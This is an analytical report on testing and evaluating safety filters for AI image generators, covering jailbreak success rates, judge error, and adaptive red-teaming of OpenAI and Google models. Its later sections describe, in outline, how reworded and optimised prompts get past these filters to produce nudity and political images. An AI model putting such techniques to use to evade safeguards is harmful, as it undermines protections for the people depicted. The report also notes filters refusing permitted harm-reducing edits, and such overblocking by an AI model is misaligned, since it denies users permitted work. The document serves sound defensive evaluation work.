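A developer can measure a filter's miss rate for one product by labelling pictures from its own generator. With 300 violating pictures, a miss rate of 10% is accurate to within about 3.4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a filter that works only on photographs.

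### Judging the upload, request and result together

An edit involves an uploaded picture, an instruction and a result, and a filter that checks only one of them can misjudge the edit. Yang and colleagues measured how much the uploaded picture matters to deployed systems. They took 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the system to obscure harmful content, and three asked for something harmful. The table shows the share of edits that each system blocked, calculated from the published rates of allowed edits:

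| Upload | Instruction | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's GPT Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Safe | Harm-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe | Harm-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

When the instruction was harmful, the uploaded image had almost no effect on whether the systems blocked the edit. With a neutral instruction, an unsafe upload raised the share of blocked edits by only 14 to 16 percentage points. The systems also blocked about a fifth of requests to obscure something harmful, which a sensible policy would normally allow.

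Wording seems to have mattered a lot even among the harmful instructions. OpenAI's system blocked one every time but allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation service gave the two texts the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals.

The systems did respond to what the uploaded picture showed when it was sexual. In the sexual category, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the long history of nudity detection. Four years after Rando and colleagues found a filter that covered only sexual content, sexual content is still the category in which an uploaded picture is most likely to change the decision.

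A harmless picture on a risky theme can also put a system off. Google's editor blocked 10.9% of neutral and harm-reducing edits to the safe pictures in the table, but only 3.6% of the same edits to ordinary pictures unrelated to any risk. For OpenAI's the figures were 7.0% and 0.7%. (Yang and colleagues give 14.0% and 11.5% as the higher figures, but those also include harm-reducing edits to unsafe pictures.)

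Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system allowed each edit but did not judge the finished picture. They acknowledge that brightening a violent photograph may do no new harm, so allowing a neutral edit was not always a mistake. The tests used `gemini-2.5-flash-image` and `gpt-image-1-mini`, neither of which is its maker's newest model. OpenAI's current system, which analyses the upload and the instruction together, may do better.

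A safety reasoning model that receives the upload, the instruction and the result can compare them. If the upload shows a wounded man and the instruction is to blur the wounds, the model can check whether they are less visible in the result and, if so, allow the edit even though the upload breaks the rules. The same comparison lets it enforce the earlier rule against undressing people. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) already describes a combined check, a filter that uses the relation between prompt and picture as context.

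### Pictures that are harmful in use

Some pictures break the rules without showing anything shocking. A forged medical record looks like any other medical record, and a diagram of a dangerous procedure may contain only arrows and labels. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm, because it comes from what people can do with the picture. They tested filters on 500 such pictures from recent generators, all confirmed as harmful by human reviewers, and on 200 harmless pictures of the same types:

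| Filter | Input | Harmful pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and picture | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general written policy | Picture | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | Picture | 90.8% |

Adding the prompt nearly tripled the share that Llama Guard 4 caught. The comparison has no result for the prompt alone, so some of the gain may come from prompts that were recognizably harmful without the image. The gain could be smaller on reworded requests.

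In the last row, Zhu and colleagues replaced one general verdict with a series of narrower ones. They distinguish five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each function, the model checks whether the picture contains relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the picture's design supports it. It also checks for context that makes the picture harmless. The picture fails if all three conditions hold for any function and no such context applies.

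The 90.8% probably overstates how well the method works, because Zhu and colleagues organised the test and the method around the same five functions. The filter blocked none of the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as about 1.5%. Even so, the 28-point improvement with the same underlying model suggests that builders should write policies as specific conditions rather than lists of topics.

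An image guardrail needs to be tested again when its written policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) finds that existing guardrails generalise poorly from one policy to another. Even a model that can read a new rule may apply something closer to the rule it learned in training.

### What a joint check cannot establish

A joint check still needs a consent record to establish whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit. It also cannot always distinguish a forged invoice from a real plumber's, because the two can be identical and the plumber may have good reason to ask for a new layout. A picture of a long queue outside a polling station can illustrate an article about turnout, but someone can also post it later with a false caption about a closed station. The check cannot detect that caption because it has not been written yet. A better image filter would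 not help much with harms like these. An operator can instead limit what the generator produces, for example by refusing realistic official documents, or deal with misuse after someone reports it.

### Coverage, delay and cost

Operators usually choose among several kinds of image filter, and the cheapest cover the fewest harms. OpenAI's free moderation service checks pictures only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch are paid alternatives. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues found in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) that simple changes to a picture could reverse the verdicts of all three services, and they advise against relying on any one of them alone.

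| Check | Coverage | Delay per picture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original checker | Sexual content | Short | The operator's own hardware |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Sexual content, violence, self-harm | One call to the service | Free |
| LlavaGuard | More than ten categories, with an adjustable policy | More than 4 seconds | The operator's own hardware |
| GPT-4V with a written policy, in 2024 | Eleven categories | About 3 seconds | About 2 cents |
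| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | Five harmful functions | 1.57 calls on average | About 1.6 times that of a single call, if calls cost the same |

The delay figure for LlavaGuard comes from *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on a two-stage filter for children's services. It also notes that the makers of ShieldGemma 2 exclude harm that arises only from text and picture together, such as an innocent photograph with a threatening caption. A long list of categories can therefore still omit this kind of harm.

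How much a few seconds matter depends on the generator. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an edit took an average of 6.1 seconds with Google's system and 17.6 seconds with OpenAI's. A four-second check would lengthen the wait by about two thirds for Google's system and by less than a quarter for OpenAI's. The cost is a bigger problem. At the 2024 price of 2 cents per check, checking 4 billion pictures a week would cost $80 million a week, and each check would cost more than the 1.1 cents that Yang and colleagues paid OpenAI for an edit. Current prices differ, but an operator can repeat the calculation with its own figures.

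A filter can save some time by checking an image before it is finished. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and a small classifier can examine the noise that the model predicts at one of these steps. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 91.3% for such a classifier on two outside sets of prompts. At the threshold that caught 95% of violations, however, the classifier also flagged 21% of permitted requests, far too many for a public service. The method also requires access to the generator's internals, which a company that rents a generator doesn't have.

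Operators can also combine lightweight filters and block an image if any one of them flags it. *MONET* (2026), a collection of training images, used three classifiers this way, accepting some wrongful removals in return for fewer misses. This trade-off works well for a dataset, where losing one image among more than 100 million hardly matters, but in a product users notice each false block as a refusal.

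The two-stage design described earlier, with a safety reasoning model behind a cheap filter, costs far less than running the model on every picture. If the second stage receives 2% of the pictures, the cost falls from $80 million to $1.6 million. But the second stage never receives pictures that score low because of context shift, or forged records with nothing shocking in them. To check these, the operator needs a rule that doesn't depend on the score, such as sending every realistic document and every edit of a photograph of a person to the reasoning model.

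## Testing the filter before release

Before release, testers need to try several kinds of request with the prompt filter, generator and image filter running together, as they will for the public.

### Five tests with separate results

| Test | What the testers send | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | Violations in their most typical form | Miss rate for each category |
| Reworded requests | Concepts and kinds of rewording held out of training | Miss rate for each kind |
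| Permitted look-alikes | Hard negatives, plus a sample of everyday requests | A false block rate for each group |
| Open search | Whatever people think of, without a script | Distinct failures and the number of attempts |
| Adaptive test | Attempts that change in response to what the system blocks | Attack success rate within a stated number of requests |

Obvious cases, reworded requests and look-alikes can form a fixed test set, whose prompts stay the same from one version of the system to the next. Testers use open search and adaptive testing to look for failures that nobody has written down yet. Averaging the results would hide a bad one, and a low false block rate can't make up for a high miss rate. In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues ran benchmark, adversarial and multilingual tests of recent models as separate evaluations.

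The developer should set a limit for each result before anyone sees the numbers, because people tend to adjust a limit set afterward to fit the results. The limit also determines how many prompts the test needs. If a filter misses none of 300 violating requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, the filter would have to miss none of about 3,000.

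When the system blocks a request, testers should rerun it with the filters off, in a closed environment, to see what the generator would have drawn. Otherwise they can't tell a prevented violation from an unnecessary block. Requests for sexual pictures of children are an exception, because making such a picture is generally a crime even in a test.

A filter needs to be tested separately in each product setting, because a test of the app alone can miss failures in the API. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release from a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, reports that ChatGPT refused certain requests in its app but fulfilled them through the API.

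### Open search by people

The precedent for an open search is a public competition that ran from July to October 2023, in which Quaye, Parrish and colleagues invited people to find prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures (*Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Such prompts are close to what this report calls reworded requests. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the generators' names. If they found a harmful picture, they could submit it and answer questions about how the prompt worked, what harm the picture showed and whom it targeted.

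The competition drew 214 people who tried at least one prompt, and 88 who submitted something. It produced over 10,000 prompt-image pairs with machine safety labels. About 1,500 of these pairs were submissions, which also have human labels. Participants reported using no particular method of attack for half of the submissions.

Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, with five raters for each. A rating took just over five minutes on average, so the checking must have taken roughly 630 hours. A submission earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. Quaye and colleagues then multiplied each participant's total by a score for variety, which gave them a reason to look for different failures after finding one.

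The results still depended heavily on who took part. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied more than a third of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a random sample of that person's work. Website statistics suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa. A company that wants to find failures in other languages and cultures has to recruit people who know them.

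Participants marked 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters saw sexually explicit content in 769. Participants marked 407 submissions for stereotypes and bias, but at least three raters saw them in only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds shape what they see as a stereotype, and the raters were probably a less diverse group than the participants. A tester who kept only majority verdicts would have concluded that stereotypes were hardly a problem, so it is better to publish the individual votes.

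Quaye and colleagues also compared the human labels with those of Google's own safety classifiers, five for text and seven for pictures:

| Verdict | Prompts | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to both | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| Unsafe only according to the classifiers | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Unsafe only according to people | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Unsafe according to both | 14.8% | 60.6% |

The 32.8% and 9.9% are shares of all submissions, so they understate the miss rates. The classifiers missed 69% of the prompts (32.8 out of every 47.6) and 14% of the pictures that people considered unsafe. The rule for combining votes makes the classifiers look somewhat worse than they were, because an item counted as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe, even if some of the others were only unsure.

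People and classifiers agreed that 657 of the prompts were safe, yet 64% of those prompts came with a picture that people rated unsafe. The competition rewarded pairing safe prompts with unsafe pictures, so the 64% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. But these pairs give developers hundreds of examples of violations that only an image filter could have stopped.

The generators and classifiers in the competition are long out of date, but a developer can still copy the method, including saving every attempt. An open search can't provide a miss rate, because people choose where to look and spend more time where they succeed. Developers can also hire outsiders. Black Forest Labs (2026) worked with the company Cinder to red-team its FLUX.2 models before each of five releases. Anyone could download those models, so finding faults before release was especially important.

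### The judge is also a proxy

Every rate in these tests depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a picture breaks the rules. When the judge is a model, its score is a proxy for harm, like the score of the filter it checks.

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured how far such judges can be wrong. The researchers work for White Circle, an AI security company. Members of the team labelled about 1,300 pictures from several generators as no violation, borderline or explicit, and only the explicit ones counted as violations. They then compared automatic judges with these labels. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed, and recall is the share of confirmed violations that the judge flagged. The table gives precision first and recall second, for nudity:

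| Generator | Violations in the sample | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL2 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 67%, 70% | 35%, 79% | 67%, 8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 68%, 71% | 33%, 95% | 71%, 24% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 56%, 91% | 29%, 95% | 17%, 5% |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 87%, 76% | 70%, 83% | 88%, 55% |

Gemini judged the pictures by strict written criteria. NudeNet found about 4 of the 53 violations in the DALL·E 3 sample, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that DALL·E 3 was far safer than it was. InternVL2, an openly available vision-language model, found most of the violations, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

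NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai than on DALL·E 3, and Leonardo.ai also let through far more nudity in White Circle's attacks. DALL·E 3's own filters had probably already blocked the nudity that a detector like NudeNet recognises, leaving mostly nudity that such detectors miss. Testers should therefore avoid a judge that resembles the filter, because the two tend to miss the same pictures.

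An automated search against a weak judge can also overstate how often attacks succeed. The search selects for a high score from the judge, so it can end up with pictures that the judge flags but people consider harmless. When White Circle re-ran several older attack methods with better judging, the methods' success rates fell to near zero.

The judge's threshold matters too. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried several thresholds for Gemini on 582 pictures, of which people had labelled 216, or 37%, as explicit. The last column follows from the precision and recall:

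| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 39% | 15% |

A tester could honestly report that either 60% or 15% of the same pictures broke the rules. The result also depends on which model checks the pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261 of the 582 pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. If the tester's software records a refusal as "no violation", the measured rate will be too low.

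The human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity but only 0.24 for hate, so some of the judge's apparent errors on hateful pictures may be cases on which people disagree. All the annotators came from the research team and worked without detailed instructions or examples. An outside group with a written rule would have been a stronger check.

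### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's precision and recall can correct for its errors. Suppose that the judge flags *F* of *N* pictures. Of these, *F* × precision are real violations. If there are *V* violations in total, the judge finds *V* × recall of them. Both expressions count the violations that the judge flagged correctly, so *V* = *F* × precision / recall. Dividing by *N* gives

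true rate = measured rate × precision / recall.

Suppose a judge with Gemini's precision (0.68) and recall (0.71) for GPT-Image-2 flags 50 of 1,000 pictures. About 34 of the flags are correct, and 34 / 0.71 ≈ 48, so the true rate is about 4.8%. The measured rate of 5% is nearly right because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out. NudeNet, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.24, would flag only about 16 of the same pictures, a measured rate of 1.6%, but the same calculation would again give a true rate of just under 5%.

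The result is only as accurate as the two figures used to calculate it. Recall for GPT-Image-2 is based on 21 violating pictures, of which Gemini found 15. With so few pictures, the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%, which would put the corrected rate in the example between 4.0% and 6.8%.

Precision also falls when violations are rarer. A third of the pictures in the GPT-Image-2 sample were violations, and Gemini flagged about 7 of the 43 others by mistake. If only 20 of 1,000 pictures were violations and Gemini made errors at the same rates, it would flag 14 of the 20 and about 160 of the other 980, so its precision would be 8%, not 68%. A tester who still used 68% to correct the measured rate of 17% would get about 17% again, although the true rate is 2%. The error would probably be smaller in practice, because most ordinary pictures look less like violations than those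 in the sample, but the precision should still come from the same test as the measured rate.

The choice of pictures to label can also distort recall. White Circle chose the pictures for its main nudity sample by Gemini's own score, taking extra from the highest scores. This barely affects precision, which depends only on flagged pictures, but it can make recall look too high. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 pictures, a judge flags 500, of which 68% are violations, and 1% of the remaining 9,500 are violations too. The judge has found 340 of the 435 violations, a recall of 78%. If testers label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pictures, they will find about 68 violations among the flagged pictures and one among the unflagged, and recall will appear to be 99%.

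The testers can avoid this by giving each group its proper weight:

500 × 0.68 + 9,500 × 0.01 = 435,

or 4.35% of the 10,000 pictures. They no longer need the recall at all. But one violation among 100 unflagged pictures is a weak basis for an estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. It would be better to label 1,000 of them.

White Circle's success rates are per prompt, but its precision figures are per picture. The company generated three pictures for each prompt and counted a success if at least one broke the rules. For DALL·E 3, the judge's success rate was 24.4%. Multiplying this by the precision of 0.67 gives 16.4%, but people who checked the flagged pictures confirmed only 13.3%. Checking every flag by hand is safer if there are few enough, and White Circle did this for its main results, but it still misses violations the judge never flagged.

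### What OpenAI's fixed test set measures

OpenAI tests its image generators with prompts that it designed to produce violations in every category it tracks. An automated judge sorts each outcome into a safe picture, a blocked violation or a violation that the user would have seen. For Images 2.5, which comes in a faster version called Flare and a more detailed one called Sunburst, OpenAI published these results:

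| Model | Safe picture | Violation blocked | Violation shown | Shown, as a share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the closest to a miss rate. On this measure, the safeguards did no better with Flare than with Images 2.0. The share of prompts that led to a visible violation fell from 1.64% to 1.41% because the generator drew safe pictures more often. The calculation counts every blocked request as a violation, although the generator might have drawn something harmless for some of them.

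None of the differences in violations shown is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and there were few of these. In the sexual category, the published rates of 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0 are consistent with 2 and 4 violations in 193 prompts. These counts are too small to rule out that Flare's true rate is double that of Images 2.0, even though its measured rate is half. If OpenAI had used separate prompts for each model, it would have needed roughly 45,000 per model to reliably detect a change from 1.64% to 1.41%. Using the same prompts for both models reduces that number.

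OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to this set of prompts and to the safeguards as configured for the test. Because the prompts are deliberately difficult, the percentages don't show how often ordinary users see a violation. The card gives no precision or recall for the judge, so outsiders can't apply the correction above.

OpenAI tested the safeguards for Images 2.6 on 3,077 difficult prompts, according to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). Violations got past the safeguards on 1.72% of the prompts with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. Both rates are higher than those in the Images 2.5 card, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the two releases.

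This is probably because the prompts changed. On 3,077 prompts, 2.14% is 66 violations and 1.41% would be about 43. That gap would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, however many of the violations occurred on the same prompts. So if OpenAI used the same test as before, the older Flare must have scored above 1.41% on the new prompts. Comparing only the headline figures in the two cards would wrongly suggest that Flare had become much less safe.

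Images 2.6 can also make short animations, in which the movement or the order of the frames can break a rule even if every frame is harmless on its own. Arab48 reports that OpenAI added stricter limits for some animations and acknowledges that such violations are still hard to detect. Developers need new test cases whenever a generator gains an ability like this, because the old ones don't cover it.

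### An adaptive test of the same change

White Circle's program uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. It used 2,500 requests to search for effective approaches, then 1,500 to apply the best ones. On GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, its confirmed success rate was 1.5% during the search and 3.3% afterwards. On DALL·E 3, the rate rose from 5.2% to 13.3%. Any report of an adaptive test therefore has to include the number of requests, because stopping early makes the system look safer.

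The company later tested newer models. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare had a success rate of 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, according to EURweb, which cites the site Startup Fortune. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 had a rate of 20.7%, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's test had found a small improvement, if anything, between the same two OpenAI models:

| | OpenAI's test | White Circle's test |
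|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1.64% | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.41% | 7.8% |
| Requests | The same prompts for both models | A search that adapts to each model |
| Category | All categories | Nudity |
| Setting | OpenAI's complete safeguards | For the older model, the API with moderation set to "auto" |
| Counts as a failure | A violation shown for a prompt | A violation in at least one of three pictures |
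| Judge | Automated labels | Gemini, with people confirming the older model's violations |

Failure rates per prompt are not comparable to rates per picture, because a prompt that produces three pictures gives the generator three chances to fail. If the chances were independent, 3.3% per prompt would correspond to 1.1% per picture, and 7.8% to 2.7%. But White Circle reportedly counted the same way for the newer models, so the counting method can't explain why the rate went up.

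Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the reported jump. The 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so 3.3% is about 16 successes, while a retest of the same size would have had about 39. A gap that large would be unlikely if the prompts were independent, but the program wrote them all from a handful of approaches. Luck in the search also affects the result. On a local test system that did not change, Kharlapenko and colleagues got success rates between 3.7% and 5.6% from different runs of the search, a much narrower range than the reported jump.

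A difference in judging could explain more of the rise. The 3.3% counts only violations that people confirmed, and Gemini's own figure was 5.1%. If the 7.8% is also Gemini's figure, the rise is from 5.1% to 7.8%. EURweb mentions criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could describe either method. It does not give the number of requests in the retest or the moderation setting, and changing that setting from "auto" to "low" could raise the rate by itself.

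White Circle has offered two explanations, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026). More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. White Circle has not proved either explanation.

White Circle also stands to gain from alarming results. Its sales page *AI Safety for Creative Tools* offers stress tests and protection to makers of such tools. In Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), White Circle founder Denis Shilov argues that governments should require independent testing because the laboratories currently evaluate their own safety and publish their own results. He has a point, and OpenAI has an equally strong interest in reassuring results. In White Circle's favour, its researchers published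 the human checks that nearly halved their success rate on DALL·E 3.

Both companies' results can be correct. The newer model may handle OpenAI's existing prompts about as well as the older one did, yet make it easier for a persistent user to find new requests that get past its safeguards. OpenAI's test can't rule this out because it included few sexual prompts and did not adapt them. White Circle's figures are a good reason to investigate Flare, but too little is known about the retest to conclude that Flare's safeguards became less than half as effective.

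A developer can compare the old and new versions of its system by running the adaptive test on both, with the same number of requests, settings and judge. Each version needs several independent runs, because a single search can succeed by luck. People should then check the flagged pictures and a random sample of the rest without knowing which version produced them. If the new version still does clearly worse in one category, good results on the fixed test set are not enough to justify releasing it. Infobae reports that, according to White Circle researcher Dmitrii Kharlapenko, the field has no agreed minimum standards for such tests. For now, each developer therefore has to decide how large a difference should delay a release.

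## Do simple attacks work better than elaborate ones?

A simple attack here means a request that someone writes in ordinary language without special tools. An elaborate attack uses a program that tries many wordings, calculates changes to the wording from a model's internal workings, or trains another model to write requests. If simple attacks work better, a developer with a fixed budget for adaptive tests should spend most of it on people who reword requests rather than on software that searches for wordings.

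The claim combines four separate ones, which need different evidence:

- Simple attacks succeed more often per attempt.
- They achieve more for the same effort.
- More people are able to try them.
- They keep working for longer once developers start repairing the filter.

Simple and elaborate attacks can be hard to tell apart, because a long search may end in a sentence that anyone could have written. White Circle's program made thousands of requests, but its prompts were in natural language. A prompt filter that checks only the text would treat such a prompt the same way whether a program or a person wrote it. The search does affect the resources an attack requires and who can carry it out.

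### Four checks before comparing studies

Two published success rates are comparable only if the target system, the judge, the number of tries and the denominator match, or if someone can correct for the differences.

The number of tries can matter more than the method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper on chatbots that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The first method had 392 tries at each forbidden request, and the second had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. The two percentages therefore can't show which method is better.

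Part of the confusion comes from how success is measured. In most studies, the attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which the attack eventually worked, not the share of attempts that worked, so more attempts per request raise the rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues then gave plain requests the same advantage by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older chatbot model, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier comparison with about as many tries, the best of 17 elaborate methods had reached 88% on this model, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly forbidden. Of the ten in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues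 considered one a clear violation if answered, seven borderline and two harmless. The 83% is a useful baseline for the elaborate methods but a poor measure of how unsafe the model was.

A poor judge can even rank weaker methods above stronger ones. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 chatbot answers to 17 kinds of attack. The crudest judge counted every answer without a refusal as a success. It overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the methods correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to favour the methods that people rated lower. The paper's own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, reached correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 in its two versions. Judges have improved since then, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*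 (2026) finds that the choice of judge can still change the conclusions about success.

Using the same judge for both attacks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a judge's false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then on average

measured rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. A judge classifies 80% of the outputs from each system correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the real failures and 30% of the other outputs on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. A judge's error rates can also differ between attack methods. For example, an attack made of meaningless character strings may confuse a chatbot into giving garbled answers, which some judges mistake for harmful ones.

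### Success per attempt on an old model

The most direct comparison for images is *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026). It compared five plain-language approaches with six elaborate methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022 (the results table labels it 1.5). The researchers generated four pictures per prompt and counted a success if at least one got through and broke the rules, according to automatic safety checkers.

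The best plain approach averaged 71.5% across three checkers, and the best elaborate method averaged 86.6%. The published averages for the plain approaches don't quite match the results for the individual checkers, and one is too low by ten percentage points. The following table uses recalculated averages, with each group ranked separately:

| Rank in its group | Elaborate, four pictures | Elaborate, one picture | Plain, four pictures | Plain, one picture |
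|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 65.8% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 55.0% | 53.0% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 52.0% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 37.9% | 20.2% | 45.5% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 10.4% | – | – |

With four pictures per prompt, three elaborate methods beat every plain approach, and two lost to all of them. The elaborate methods averaged 58% and the plain approaches 55%. The choice of method within a group mattered far more than the choice between groups. A tester who compared the best plain approach with one of the weaker elaborate methods could honestly report that simple attacks win by 21 to 47 points.

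The extra pictures helped less than independent tries would have. At 52.6% per picture, four independent tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time, but the actual rate was 71.6%. More than a quarter of the prompts failed on all four tries, so some of the others must have worked on most of theirs.

Mustafa and colleagues also tried the five plain approaches on four newer systems: Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. The best approach succeeded in 69% to 74% of attempts, depending on the system, and the worst in 49% to 54%. They didn't test elaborate methods on these systems, so we can't tell from their results which kind of attack works better there.

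The rates may also be unreliable. Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each approach on each system, but four of the 20 published rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes. For example, 62.33% of 150 is about 93.5. The researchers judged success using existing checkers and their own inspection of the pictures, and acknowledge that human judgment might differ. White Circle's search, in which people confirmed each violation, reached a rate of only 9.5% on one of Google's image models. The two studies tested different versions and content, but the wide gap suggests that many of the successes on Gemini would not have met White Circle's stricter criteria.

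### Success per attempt on commercial systems

Several elaborate methods that did well on openly available models failed on a commercial one. When Kharlapenko and colleagues re-ran three of them on openly available models, the success rates were 92% to 100%, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% under human review. The methods' own judges also gave them 0%, so the drop was due to the harder target rather than the stricter human review.

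Another method's measured success depended largely on the judge. With NudeNet as the judge, it succeeded on DALL·E 3 with 17 of 33 prompts, or 52%. A stricter judge found only three violating pictures among 990, or 0.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of pictures. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, so the method succeeded with at most 9% of prompts under the stricter judge, which is still far below 52%.

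The re-runs may understate what the original methods can do. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them best-effort reproductions, since some methods depend on private training data or carefully chosen starting prompts, and the team had to rebuild at least two from the published descriptions. The team was also promoting its own automated search, which reached 13.3% on DALL·E 3. The re-runs are good evidence against several older elaborate methods, but they don't show that simple attacks would have done better, because the team did not ask people to write plain requests under the same conditions.

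A study of political images includes a very simple attack, the direct request. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *PC²*, wrote 240 requests for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in politically charged scenes. In November 2025, they tested these requests in ChatGPT with three different language models in front of the same image generator. They also had software produce many reformulations of each request and either picked one at random or selected one by a score:

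| Request | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random reformulation | 27.9% | 25.4% | 31.7% |
| Selected reformulation | 86.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% |

The system blocked all the direct requests, so simple wording alone did not get past it. Selected reformulations succeeded 2.4 to 3.1 times as often as random ones. The same software produced both kinds, so this comparison shows the benefit of choosing among candidates, not of a person's plain wording.

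Choi and colleagues also ran three earlier methods against GPT-4o on about half of the requests. These succeeded 0%, 5% and 8% of the time. Some of their prompts got past the filter, but the resulting pictures either no longer showed a recognisable politician or had lost their political meaning. The rewording had lowered both the filter's score and *h*, the chance of a forbidden picture.

People judged these pictures, which makes the results more credible than those from automatic checkers. Five annotators agreed closely in a pilot (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84), although only one of them judged each picture in the main test. The rates may still be somewhat inflated because Choi and colleagues had tuned the selection to each model and sometimes gave a second instruction in the same conversation when the first produced no picture.

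Simple attacks do not generally work better than elaborate ones. The best optimised attack beat the best plain one on Stable Diffusion, and selected wordings beat random ones in ChatGPT. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a good plain request can beat a poor or outdated elaborate method. None of these studies compares skilled human writers with a strong search method on the same current commercial generator, giving both the same number of tries and using human judges to assess the results.

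### Why ordinary language can win

A fluent request looks like millions of permitted requests, so a filter can't easily block it without blocking some of them too. Odd strings of characters are much easier to detect. In the Latent Guard tests, the language model was more accurate on the set with optimised requests than on the sets with explicit requests or synonyms. The requests had been optimised against other software, and a model that reads whole sentences may have flagged their unusual wording.

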